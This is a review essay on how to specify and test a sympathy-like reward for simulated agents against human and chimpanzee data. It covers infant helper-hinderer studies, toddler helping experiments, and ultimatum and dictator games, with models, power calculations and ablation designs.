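In the one report on much younger babies, *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian, Tina and Hamlin, 2025), babies about five days old looked longer at simple films of one figure helping another than at films of one hindering another. Babies that young have had very little time to learn, so this result bears more directly on innateness than any study of six-month-olds. It needs independent replication, though, and it is especially hard to say why one film holds a newborn's attention longer.

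### What an agent's reach would measure

Instead of reaching, a simulated agent chooses between the two characters according to the values it has learned for them. Suppose the agent has the simple sympathy reward from the first section, *k* × *f* × *e*. When the climber reaches the top, the agent attributes pleasure to it, receives a positive reward, and comes to value the helper because the helper was present. When the climber ends up at the bottom, the hinderer loses value in the same way. If an inanimate object replaces the climber, *e* is zero because the object has no feelings, and the value of the character pushing it doesn't change.

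The agent must therefore work out what the climber wants. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) found that infants and toddlers evaluated two helpers differently, in line with their developing understanding of how one action serves as a means to another. An agent without that understanding would choose at random however strong its sympathy was, a construct mismatch in which a missing ability hides the drive. The reward also depends on *f*, whether the climber counts as a friend, and the infant has never met the climber. A reliable preference for helpers would suggest that *f* is above zero even for strangers.

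The choice itself needs a rule. A common one in reinforcement learning is

P(helper) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*))

where *d* is the helper's learned value minus the hinderer's and *β* sets how strictly the agent follows its values. Doubling *k* doubles *d*, but halving *β* cancels the change exactly. An experimenter could therefore fit 55 per cent or 93 per cent with any positive *k*, simply by adjusting *β*. The percentage of infants who reach for the helper cannot calibrate the strength of a drive unless some other task has already fixed *β*.

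Patterns across experiments are more informative. Suppose each act of helping gives the agent a reward *r* of 1 and each act of hindering gives −1, and that the agent updates the value *V* of the rabbit involved, starting from zero, by

*V* ← *V* + *η*(*r* − *V*)

With a learning rate *η* of 0.5, the agent gives recent acts more weight than early ones. The table compares the infants in the ball experiments with this agent and with one that averages all the acts it has seen.

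| | Both rabbits consistent | Odd act last | Odd act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in value, recent acts count more | 1.88 | 0.94 | 1.88 |
| Difference in value, plain average | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Infants who looked longer at the more helpful rabbit | 22 of 24 | 27 of 48 | 35 of 69 |

When the odd act comes first, the agent with the learning rate of 0.5 should prefer the more helpful rabbit as strongly as when both rabbits are consistent, but the infants' preference disappeared. If that finding holds, the agent's drive may be right and its learning rule wrong, and comparing the agent with infants in a single experiment would not reveal this. However, the order of the acts could account for some of the drop in the infants' preference. The rabbits took turns in the first experiment, while in the other two each rabbit completed all its acts before the other began, and Woo and colleagues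 did not test consistent rabbits in that second order.

Older findings about intentions test the reward more sharply. Schlingloff and colleagues cite work in which infants preferred a character who tried to help and failed to one who tried to hinder and failed. When a hinderer fails, the protagonist gets what it wants, so an agent rewarded only for the protagonist's final feelings should prefer the failed hinderer. To reproduce the infants' choice, the reward would have to depend on what the characters were trying to do. But this finding, like the hill experiment, comes from a tradition of small studies, and nobody should reject a specification for failing this test before a large replication.

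### Preference or surprise

Infants look longer both at things they like and at things they did not expect. In the 2007 hill study, ten-month-olds looked longer when the climber went up to the hinderer than when it went up to the helper, although infants of the same age reached for the helper. The usual interpretation is that they were surprised because they expected the climber to approach the character that had helped it. In the ball experiment, Woo and colleagues instead interpret longer looking at the helper as liking, assuming that looking and reaching both reflect the infant's evaluation. Schlingloff and colleagues compared reaching with looking during the events themselves and found that exactly half of their infants, the rate expected by chance, reached for the character they had watched longer.

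In an agent, liking and surprise are separate quantities. Liking is a learned value that depends on the reward function, while surprise is usually measured as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the agent gave the event. Suppose the agent has seen a rabbit help four times and now gives helping a probability of 5/6 and hindering 1/6. Its surprise would be 0.26 bits if the rabbit helps and 2.58 bits if it hinders. An agent with no social drive could have the same figures, because they depend only on what it has learned to predict.

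The two readings lead to different predictions in the ball experiment. While both rabbits stand on the screen and clap, an agent that looks at what it values should look at the helper, but an agent that looks at what surprises it has no reason to favour either. When the usually helpful rabbit takes the ball, the agent that looks at surprises should look much longer. The infants did not clearly do so. Their looking rose from 9.57 to 11.10 seconds after the inconsistent rabbit changed its behaviour, and from 10.21 to 10.40 seconds on the matching trial for the consistent one. The two rises did not differ significantly. An experimenter who decides what looking represents only after running the simulation could make either agent fit, so the decision belongs in the plan.

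Existing tests of infant-like understanding in machines measure surprise. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Gandhi, Stojnić, Lake and Dillon introduced in 2021, a program is shown short films of simple moving shapes. For example, a shape may go to the same object in several films. The objects then swap places, and the program is shown one film in which the shape goes to its usual object and another in which it goes to the usual place. The program passes if it rates the second film as more surprising. Other tasks test whether a program predicts that agents will take efficient routes, have preferences of their own, and remove a barrier that blocks their goal. Stojnić and colleagues later showed the films to 11-month-olds. The infants expected agents to pursue objects rather than places and to move efficiently, and the neural networks in the comparison failed to reproduce the infants'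 expectations. Networks have since improved. In 2024, Bortoletto and colleagues reported that their system, IRENE, had achieved the best scores yet on three of the benchmark's five tasks.

AGENT, which Shu and colleagues also published in 2021, works in a similar way with three-dimensional animations. Its scenarios cover goal preferences, efficient action, obstacles the viewer cannot see, and the trade-off between a goal's value and the effort of reaching it. The developers checked their films against adults' ratings of surprise. One model inferred goals by assuming that agents plan sensibly, and it generalized better to new scenarios than a neural network trained on the films.

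Neither benchmark originally included a helper or a hinderer. They can test whether an agent understands the climber's goal, as the hill task requires. But a program trained only to predict the next frame could pass them without caring what happens to the climber, so a high score is no evidence of a social drive.

### How precise the human figure is

Suppose the true rate of choosing the helper is 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing it from 50 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a study needs

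*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

infants. For a true rate of 65 per cent, 85 would do. ManyBabies 4 had 567 in its two conditions together, and it had to test 1,018 to get them. At that rate of exclusion, 780 usable infants would require about 1,400 babies, all in one condition. Showing that infants treat helping differently from the pushing of an inanimate object would take about 1,560 usable infants per condition if the rates were 55 and 50 per cent.

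If the 567 infants were split evenly, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, and the 95 per cent interval for choosing the helper is roughly 43.5 to 55.2 per cent. That excludes a rate near the original 93 per cent, at least for these films, but only just excludes a weak preference above 55 per cent.

The same uncertainty limits the test of an agent. Suppose the experimenter sets an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points and runs the agent so many times that its own rate has no error. With a human standard error of 3 points, the 90 per cent interval for the difference extends about 4.9 points either side. An agent that chooses the helper in 49.34 per cent of runs passes, but one at 50 per cent fails, because its interval reaches 5.5 points. With a margin of 6 points, an agent that chooses at random passes. More runs can't narrow the interval, since all the remaining error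 comes from the infant data. If the true human rate is close to 50 per cent, the best-matching agent may be one with no preference between helper and hinderer.

### Liking helpers and wanting to help

Even a firm preference for helpers could come from several different drives. An agent rewarded only for its own food could learn that characters who help others tend to help it too, and reach for the helper with no concern for the climber. This fits how Schlingloff and colleagues describe the innate moral core, as a set of abilities that lets infants recognize and choose potentially cooperative partners. The infant has gained nothing from the helper so far, but it may gain something later. An agent that enjoys watching things bounce would also choose the helper, provided the climber bounces at the top.

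Krupenye and Hare reported in 2018 that bonobos tended to choose the hinderer in similar tasks. In other experiments bonobos help strangers get food, so an animal may help others without preferring helpers. Krupenye and Hare suggest that the apes may take hindering as a sign of dominance and want a powerful ally.

In a simulation, the experimenter can separate these possibilities by training copies of the agent with different reward functions. One copy has the sympathy term, another is rewarded only for its own food and has lived among characters who are consistently helpful or unhelpful, and a third is rewarded for seeing bouncing. Removing the bounce should remove the third copy's preference. The second should lose its preference if it is raised in a world where those who help others are no more likely to help it. Nobody can raise babies in such a world, so there is no human data for this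 comparison. A more direct test of concern for the climber is to let the agent do the pushing when it has to give something up to do so.

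## Spontaneous helping in toddlers and chimpanzees

Infants in helper-hinderer studies only choose between characters, but toddlers about a year older can help someone themselves. Psychologists have mostly studied instrumental helping, which means helping another individual reach a practical goal, such as getting back a dropped pen. Helping takes effort and the child gets nothing for it, so it is closer than a preference between puppets to what a social drive should produce.

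### The 2006 experiments

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave 24 infants aged 18 months ten tasks in which an adult they had just met had trouble doing something. In some, he reached unsuccessfully for an object, such as a marker he had dropped. In others, he bumped into a cabinet's closed doors while carrying magazines, a book slipped off the stack he was building, or he tried to reach a spoon through a small hole in a box, unaware of a flap in its side. For ten seconds he looked only at the object. He then looked back and forth between the object and the child, and after another ten seconds he named the problem ("My marker!"). He never asked for help, rewarded it or praised it.

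Every task had a matched control in which the adult did not need help. For example, the adult threw the marker on the floor deliberately, or bumped into the cabinet while trying to lift the magazines on top of it. Children who simply liked picking up markers, opening doors or putting things back should have acted equally often in both versions. Each child saw the helping version of five tasks and the control version of the other five, so each task compared 12 children with 12 others. Children acted significantly more often when the adult had a problem in six of the ten tasks, with no significant difference in the other four. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, and 84 per cent of the helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the child.

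Other laboratories have found the same contrast. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a comparative review, reports that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru helped in such tasks but did little or nothing in the controls. The rate of helping varies more between studies. In *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, about 53 per cent of 18-month-olds returned a dropped pen on a single trial. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007), 16 of 18 infants of that age helped at least once in ten trials with an adult who reached for a pen.

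### Rewards and pupils

The controls show that children respond to the adult's goal, but not why they help. If they help to get something, rewarding them should increase helping. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello first let children help five times. One group received a toy cube for each act, which they could drop into a jingling machine; a second group received praise, and a third received nothing. Then all rewards and praise stopped, and the children had nine more chances to help, usually while playing with a musical toy they had to leave to do so. Children who had received cubes helped on 53 per cent of trials, compared with 81 per cent of trials for those who had been praised and 89 per cent for those who had received nothing.

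Warneken and Tomasello conclude that helping is intrinsically motivated and that rewards turned it into a means to an end. With 12 children per group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 13 to 59 percentage points for the difference between 53 and 89 per cent. Another 18 children never reached the test because they stayed with their parent, never helped, or helped fewer than five times, so the 89 per cent describes a selected group. *Extrinsic rewards diminish costly sharing in 3-year-olds* (2016) gives the general pattern some further support. It reports that material rewards also reduced later sharing, and that the children were not simply retaliating because their partner had stopped giving rewards.

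A simple learning agent would not reproduce this result, even with a suitable drive. Suppose helping itself gives the agent a reward of 1, a cube adds another 1, and the agent updates the value of helping with the rule from the previous section and a learning rate of 0.5. After five acts, the value is 1.94 with cubes and 0.97 without. When the cubes stop, the higher value falls towards 1 but never below it, so the agent that received cubes should help more readily than the one that didn't. To match the children, the agent would also need a way for the cubes to change how it interprets the task. The experiment therefore tests both the learning system and the drive.

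Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, tested whether children want to help someone themselves or want that person to be helped. Pupils widen with arousal, so they measured the pupils of 36 two-year-olds before and after the children met an adult reaching for a can or crayon he had dropped. Children in one group could help. Parents held back the children in the other two groups, and a second adult returned the object in one of these groups but not in the other. Pupils widened by 11 per cent when nobody helped the adult and by 4 per cent in each of the two groups where he got help. Arousal therefore rose less when the adult was helped, whether by the child or by someone else.

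This fits the reward *k* × *f* × *e*, which depends on the other person's feelings and not on who improved them. An agent that helped only to earn approval should stay unsatisfied when someone else helps instead. But with 12 children per group, the difference between helping and watching someone help could be up to 5 percentage points in either direction, nearly as much as the 7 points between help and no help.

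Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, object that pupils also widen with attention, mental effort and surprise. Children might be aroused because they want to join in with the adult, have adopted his goal as their own, or want to put things back in order. In each case, arousal should be lower once the motive is satisfied. Pletti and colleagues also point to a later experiment with 12 objects on the floor, only half of which the adult needed. Children with wider pupils picked up an object sooner, but not necessarily one he needed, and they kept picking up objects after they had collected all the useful ones. That looks more like a game with the adult than an attempt to meet his need.

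A second experiment in the same paper, *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016), provides evidence against the tidying explanation. Children's arousal rose when they saw one adult respond inappropriately to another's need, but not in a nonsocial control. This result doesn't rule out the explanation that children adopt the adult's goal, because a child who had done so might react in the same way.

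*Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* (2026) used a measure that, unlike pupil size, distinguishes pleasure from distress. Toddlers showed more happiness when they watched someone give to a puppet than when they received something themselves, and more still when they did the giving. The puppet's enthusiasm did not explain the difference. A specification based on these results would need one term for the other's need being met and another for having met it oneself. The pupil study found no evidence for the second term, but it was too small to rule it out.

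### Upbringing

Warneken and Tomasello argue that 18-month-olds are too young to have had much verbal encouragement to help. Pletti and colleagues reply that adults draw children into shared activities from early infancy, so toddlers may help because they are used to joint tasks and enjoy them.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) cite a laboratory experiment in which a caregiver's presence and encouragement did not increase toddlers' helping, though they refer to Dahl's 2015 study of helping at home as a possible exception. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), toddlers, unlike preschoolers, help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them. If so, Approval Reward is a poor explanation of toddlers' helping. However, an experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show how toddlers' helping is affected by a year of encouragement.

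Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Infants to Help*, studied longer-term influences on helping in 273 infants from rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the United Kingdom. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother had a few minutes to get her infant to put three objects in a box, and coders rated how serious and insistent she was from 0 to 3. At 16 and 22 months, the infants saw an experimenter drop cups and a bottle and reach for them. For each additional point on the mother's rating, the odds that her infant would help the experimenter were about 1.5 times as high. The odds of helping were about 3.7 times as high in rural Uganda as in the United Kingdom. If British infants helped on 30 per cent of trials, rural Ugandan infants would help on about 62 per cent. Urban Ugandan infants did not differ reliably from British ones.

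When the request came from their mothers, however, British infants put more objects in the box than either Ugandan group. A community's infants can therefore help more than others on one task and less on another, which is hard to explain by a single general level of helpfulness. The data do not show that insistence causes helping, because mothers may insist more with children who tend to comply, and mothers and children share genes. Vreden and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they replicated only part of an earlier result from Brazil and Germany. In that earlier work, insistence predicted spontaneous helping only among rural Brazilians, while explaining and pleading predicted it among urban Germans. Vreden and colleagues found a link with insistence at all three of their sites, but none with explaining and pleading in the United Kingdom.

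An innate drive is still possible, because teaching may work by acting on one. But no single rate of helping is characteristic of that drive, so an experimenter who calibrates *k* to the British or rural Ugandan rate also calibrates it to a particular upbringing. The difference between the helping and control versions is a better target because it has appeared in several countries with different rates.

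### Chimpanzees who help and chimpanzees who do not

Chimpanzees offer a comparison with less human teaching, though some have had a little. Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees that people had raised from birth. When a familiar caretaker reached for objects she needed, the three chimpanzees retrieved 5, 10 and 9 of 13. In the controls, where she did not need them, they retrieved 0, 3 and 0 of 13. They did not reliably help in tasks involving obstacles, wrong results or wrong means. People had previously rewarded them for handing over things they were already holding, but not for fetching things.

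Warneken and colleagues then tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees living in a sanctuary, with a human they hardly knew. The chimpanzees were more likely to hand over a stick if the human was reaching for it, but offering them banana did not increase helping. The 18-month-old infants showed the same pattern. In a second experiment, chimpanzees had to climb 2.5 metres to help, and infants had to get past obstacles. Both species still helped, but equally often whether or not the human was reaching. Warneken and colleagues suggest that the subjects remembered from the first experiment that the human wanted the object. This is plausible, but it means the test of effortful helping had no working control.

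In their third experiment, a chimpanzee could release a chain that held a door shut, so that an unrelated member of its group could get to food. Over the session, the rate of release rose from 67 to 89 per cent when the partner needed that door, and fell from 56 to 39 per cent when the food was behind another door. There were only nine subjects, but the growing difference is hard to explain by a general interest in the chain.

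Experiments in which chimpanzees can deliver food to others give quite different results. *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members* (Silk, Brosnan and colleagues, 2005) gave 18 chimpanzees a choice between two options. Both brought the chooser the same food, but one also brought food to a chimpanzee in the opposite or neighbouring enclosure. At a site in Louisiana, they chose the generous option 56 per cent of the time when alone and 58 per cent with a partner present. At a site in Texas, the figure was 48 per cent in both conditions. The chooser gave up no food by being generous, so even a weak *k* should have had an effect, provided *f* was positive and the chooser understood what its partner would get. The Texas chimpanzees reliably chose food for themselves when only one option provided it, which shows that they followed their own payoffs but not that they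 followed their partner's. *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities* (Vonk, Brosnan and colleagues, 2008) also found no generosity towards unrelated group members.

Later results depend heavily on the partner and the task. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, mothers and their offspring chose an option that fed both of them 79 per cent of the time, but preferred feeding only themselves to feeding only the other. Nolte and Call (2021), in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, found that chimpanzees did not pass tools to a partner, apart from one mother who gave her daughter a tool twice. The chimpanzees did not pass tools even when doing so was the only way to earn a reward for themselves, so their failure to help can't be taken as evidence of indifference to the partner.

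### Helping as a by-product

Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) argue in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* that the apparent helpers may just be interested in the apparatus. A partner rattling a door draws attention to the chain, the subject pulls it, and the partner happens to benefit. To test this, they let chimpanzees release a peg while a partner tried to shake food from a box. Releasing the peg unlocked the box for one group and locked it for the other. If the chimpanzees were trying to help, the first group should release the peg more often. At first, the two groups released it on 83 and 86 per cent of trials, and both soon lost interest.

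The chimpanzees then learned how the box worked by using it themselves. When they could get the food, the first group released the peg 96 per cent of the time and the second group never did. When the food was for a partner, both groups rarely released the peg. The first group released it no more often when the partner was at the box than when the partner was in an unconnected room.

Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, reply that the second group may only have learned to ignore the peg, which would leave usable data from six animals. They also argue that the partner's need was hard to see. Across six earlier studies, chimpanzees helped considerably more when the partner signalled a need (a standardized difference of 0.73). In their recoding of videos from the door experiment, chimpanzees did not help more when the chain moved more.

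In their *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’* (2018), Jensen, Tennie and Call say that the food box was transparent and that partners did signal. They claim that signals reduced releases in the group that could help, but they report a higher release rate with a signal (9 per cent) than without one (6 per cent). Their stronger point comes from recoding another helping study, where an active partner drew subjects to the peg, but once there, subjects released it no more often than they did for a passive partner.

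The by-product account explains the peg experiment well. It does not explain the door experiment as well, or a study cited by Melis and colleagues in which chimpanzees chose the tool their partner needed. Chimpanzees probably respond to another's visible attempt to reach a goal, at least in some settings. The evidence that they find another's success rewarding is much weaker.

### What the comparison says about innateness

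If chimpanzees help one another in a new situation, and training does not explain it, then that kind of helping does not require human teaching. But chimpanzees also learn, and those that hand things to people have often learned from people. If they do help without such training, it is also reasonable to suppose that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had a similar tendency, although it could have evolved separately in each species, driven by different rewards.

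A negative result in chimpanzees would be even weaker evidence about humans. University of Birmingham's *Chimpanzees are 'indifferent' when it comes to altruism* infers that prosocial behaviour developed after the human line split from other apes. A drive that evolved after the split would still be innate. Chimpanzee indifference therefore cannot refute a specification of a human drive, nor can chimpanzee helping confirm its details.

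### A helping task for a simulated agent

Suppose a simulated adult is stacking cups, drops one and reaches for it. The agent can fetch the cup at a cost *c*. It gives probability *p* to the adult's wanting the cup back, and expects the adult's feeling to improve by Δ*e* if that is so. With the sympathy reward, it should help when

*k* × *f* × *p* × Δ*e* > *c*

Let *f* and Δ*e* be 1, *c* be 0.2 and *k* be 0.5. If reaching makes *p* 0.9, the expected reward is 0.45 and the agent helps. If the adult bumps into a cabinet and *p* is 0.3, the expected reward is 0.15 and the agent does nothing, much like the chimpanzees in 2006. It would help with the cabinet if better goal inference raised *p* to 0.6, or if a stronger drive raised *k* to 0.8. Warneken and Tomasello mention both explanations for the difference between the species. An experimenter can read *p* directly in a simulation, but needs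 a separate test to measure it in children. In *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* (2025), 12-month-olds inferred the goal of a character that received help, but the results did not support the idea that they understand helping as making that character better off. An agent that computes Δ*e* may therefore do more than a young child does.

Varying the cost *c* would help to estimate *k*, since the agent stops helping when *c* exceeds the left-hand side. The toddler studies tried only a few modest costs, such as leaving a toy or crossing obstacles, and most children who were already helping kept helping. These results give at best a lower bound on *k*, and only for assumed values of the other terms.

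The reward function must not reward the agent for putting the cup in the adult's hand, because that would train it on the behavior being tested. The agent may learn before the test that some actions please people, as children do, but the test tasks should be new to it, and its learning should be switched off during them. Each task needs a control in which the adult throws the cup away, and the score is the difference between how often the agent hands the cup back in the task and in the control. Placing the cup on the tower should not count. Vreden and colleagues excluded it for infants because it may be helping or merely completing an action.

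In the final step, an ablation, the experimenter removes a drive and retrains the agent. Copies with only one drive each show what besides sympathy could produce the difference between the helping and control conditions. In the table, the copy with only a drive for company has learned that people who reach for things welcome contact.

| Situation | Sympathy | Completing actions | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
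| Adult drops the cup and reaches for it | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Adult throws the cup away | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Machine without feelings drops a part it needs | Leaves it | Helps | Leaves it |
| Adult drops the cup while another offers a game | Helps | Helps | Plays |

The first two rows are the design of the 2006 study, and all three copies pass, so matching that study's result supports a sympathy drive only if the other two copies fail a further test that toddlers pass. For the third row, the nearest human evidence is a finding, cited by Hepach and colleagues in their 2012 study, that children aged 18 and 25 months were more likely to help people they felt concern for. A child who only wanted to see actions completed should help everyone equally. The last row resembles a control that Pletti and colleagues propose for children, in which the child has a chance to interact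 without helping.

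## Ultimatum and dictator games

Toddlers who fetch a dropped pen give up very little, so helping studies provide only a loose lower bound on the strength of a drive. Economic games attach a price to each choice. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the division or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. In the dictator game, the second player cannot reject the division. The players are usually anonymous strangers who meet once.

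A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. A selfish dictator keeps everything. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that the ultimatum game has many other equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. For instance, if the responder would reject any offer below 40 per cent, the proposer does best to offer exactly 40. The prediction of a minimal offer also requires that responders never carry out a threat that costs them money.

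### Offers, rejections and gifts

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first ultimatum experiment, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, seven of 21 proposers offered half and the average offer was 37 per cent; when the participants played again a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

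Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4 per cent of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of offers. The median sum to be divided was only $10, but larger sums made little difference to the offers. The offered share fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest stakes, which differed about 5,000-fold relative to national income per head. Rejections became rarer as the sum grew. The rejection rate was about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to state in advance which offers they would accept, so agents and people should respond in the same format.

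The 16 per cent is a poor target because it depends on which offers responders receive. According to Güth and Kocher, responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent, but their acceptance rate quickly approaches zero below 20 per cent. The same responders' rejection rate would therefore rise from almost zero to almost 100 per cent if every proposer offered a tenth instead of half. An experimenter should compare acceptance rates at each offer, as Bin Tareaf did with his fixed schedule of nine offers.

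*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) reports that participants gave an average of about 28 per cent of their money, but few gave close to that amount. About 36 per cent of participants gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything.

In a 2010 ultimatum experiment described by Güth and Kocher, people played 100 rounds with changing partners, and their offers and demands quickly converged on an equal split. This experiment is a closer human comparison than the usual one-shot game for agents that learn over many rounds.

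### The Fehr–Schmidt model

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that is exact enough to serve as a specification. For two players it is

*U* = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

where *x* is the player's own payoff and *y* the other's. The parameter *a* measures aversion to being behind, and *b* measures aversion to being ahead.

Suppose a responder is offered a share *s* of at most one half. Accepting leaves the responder behind by (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*, so it is worth *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting gives both players zero, which is worth 0. The responder should therefore accept when

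*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, or *s* ≥ *a* / (1 + 2*a*)

The lowest acceptable share is 0.25 when *a* = 0.5 and 0.40 when *a* = 2. It stays below one half however large *a* becomes.

An experimenter can calculate *a* from a responder's threshold *s*\* as *a* = *s*\* / (1 − 2*s*\*). Near an equal split, the estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the threshold. A threshold of 0.40 implies *a* = 2, but 0.45 implies *a* = 4.5, so rounding to the nearest five per cent can more than double the estimate.

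The model also makes predictions that fail. Multiplying both payoffs by ten multiplies *U* by ten and leaves the threshold where it was, yet people reject less often when the sum is larger. A few people reject offers above one half, which the model rules out as long as *b* is below 1. In the dictator game, a player who gives a share *g* of up to one half has

*U* = (1 − *b*) + *g*(2*b* − 1)

This rises with *g* if *b* is above ½ and falls if *b* is below ½, so everyone should give either half or nothing. To produce an average of 0.28, 56 per cent would have to give half, over three times the share who do. The squared penalty in the earlier calibration example avoids this problem, but it needs different parameter values for people who give nothing and people who give half.

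### Fear of rejection

A proposer in the ultimatum game can make generous offers without caring about the responder. Suppose a selfish proposer divides 100 points and has learned that responders accept at the following rates, which are invented but resemble human behaviour.

| Offer | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Proposer's expected points | 4.5 | 16 | 42 | 54 | 50 |

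A proposer earns most by offering 40, the human average. Güth and Kocher report that a proposer facing real rejection rates also earns most by offering about 40 per cent or half. An agent with no social drive could therefore match the average human offer exactly if it learned among responders who reject low offers.

In the dictator game, the recipient has no veto, so proposers need not fear rejection. *Social preferences across different populations*, which reports meta-analyses of both games, uses the comparison to examine the "fairness hypothesis", the idea that proposers are generous only because they want to be fair. This hypothesis predicts that people will give as much in the dictator game as they offer in the ultimatum game, but average giving is 12 percentage points lower. The averages come from different experiments, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much fear of rejection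 contributes to offers.

Güth and Kocher also object that the dictator game removes both the responder's veto and the message a rejection sends about what he thinks of the offer. A proposer might dread that message as well as the loss of money, and such dread would be evidence for something like Approval Reward. Güth and Kocher therefore prefer the impunity game, in which a responder can refuse his own share but the proposer keeps hers and learns of the refusal. In the Yes-No game, another variant, the responder must accept or reject without seeing the offer, so a low offer can't provoke a rejection. Offers in its first laboratory test were lower than in the ultimatum game but higher than in the dictator game.

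### Why people reject money

A responder who rejects an offer of 20 per cent of the stake may dislike the inequality, want to punish a greedy proposer, or feel that accepting would be tolerating an insult. Rejections in the standard game don't show which motive the responder had, because each one removes the inequality, punishes the proposer and refuses the insult.

To test whether responders care only about inequality, experimenters have changed who or what makes the offer. In a 1995 study by Sally Blount, responders would on average accept as little as about $1.20 out of $10 when a random device chose the division, compared with about $2.90 when the proposer was a person who stood to gain. A 2003 brain-imaging experiment found that people also accept more low offers from a computer than from a person. Both results indicate that inequality is not the only thing that matters to responders.

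In a 2003 experiment, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher kept the human proposer but restricted the proposer's choices. The proposer could always keep 8 points and offer 2, and had at most one other option. The responder knew which options the proposer had.

| Proposer's alternative to keeping 8 and offering 2 | Responders who rejected the offer of 2 |
|---|---|
| Keep 5, offer 5 | 44% |
| Keep 2, offer 8 | 27% |
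| None | 18% |
| Keep 10, offer 0 | 9% |

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, every responder with *a* above ⅓ should reject an offer of 2, whatever the proposer could have done instead, so the rejection rate should be the same in all four rows. Because the rates differ, people evidently judge the offer partly by what it reveals about the proposer's intentions. But 18 per cent rejected it even when the proposer had no choice, so intentions can't explain every rejection. In a 2013 experiment that Güth and Kocher describe, responders accepted almost anything when proposers could choose not to find out what the responder would earn, and seem to have treated ignorance as an excuse.

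In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an unfair share gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps hers, so refusing increases the inequality and punishes nobody. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported in 2009 that 30 to 40 per cent of responders still refused, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary ultimatum game. Some refused even when the proposer would never find out. Wounded pride could explain these refusals, but inequality aversion and a wish to punish the proposer cannot.

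The generosity game also provides direct evidence against a general dislike of being behind. The proposer receives a fixed amount, say 5, and chooses the total, with the rest going to the responder. A proposer with any positive *a* and *b* should choose a total of 10, so that both get 5. Güth and Kocher report that some participants do this, but clearly more choose the largest total available and happily end up behind. The people who accept inequality here are much like those who reject it in the ultimatum game, except that nobody has treated them badly.

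Timing also affects rejections. In experiments reviewed by Güth and Kocher, responders rejected fewer unfair offers after an enforced cooling-off period and more under a tight time limit, although the effect of the time limit disappeared with repetition. A reward computed only from payoffs does not change while the responder waits, so an agent that reproduced the cooling-off effect would need something like anger that fades.

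A low human acceptance rate may therefore be the wrong target for Byrnes's programme. A responder with only Sympathy Reward, and with *f* never below zero, should accept every positive offer, because rejecting costs both players money. People who reject offers may be acting on Provocation Reward, which Byrnes wants to leave out. If an agent without spite accepts 20 per cent more often than people do, it is behaving as its designers intended.

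### Taking, earning and anonymity

Dictators give less when they can also take money, which casts doubt on gifts in the dictator game as evidence of altruism. Economists at first treated these gifts as fairly direct evidence because the game removes fear of rejection. In a 2007 experiment by John List, both players started with $5, and the dictator received another $5 to share. Seventy-one per cent of dictators gave something. That fell to 35 per cent when they could also take $1 from the other player, and to 10 per cent when they could take all $5. Nicholas Bardsley found a similar effect in 2008. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of a taking option, but Zhang and Ortmann traced this in 2014 to how he had coded the option. In their reanalysis it clearly reduced giving, while his other results held up.

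About half of List's givers seem to have stopped giving when the option to take $1 was added. A reward that depends only on the final payoffs cannot reproduce this. A dictator who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing should still prefer it after the option is added, because neither outcome has changed. Someone might prefer taking to both, but a person who gives in the first game has no reason to start taking in the Fehr–Schmidt model, or in any other model where reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the dictator gives more.

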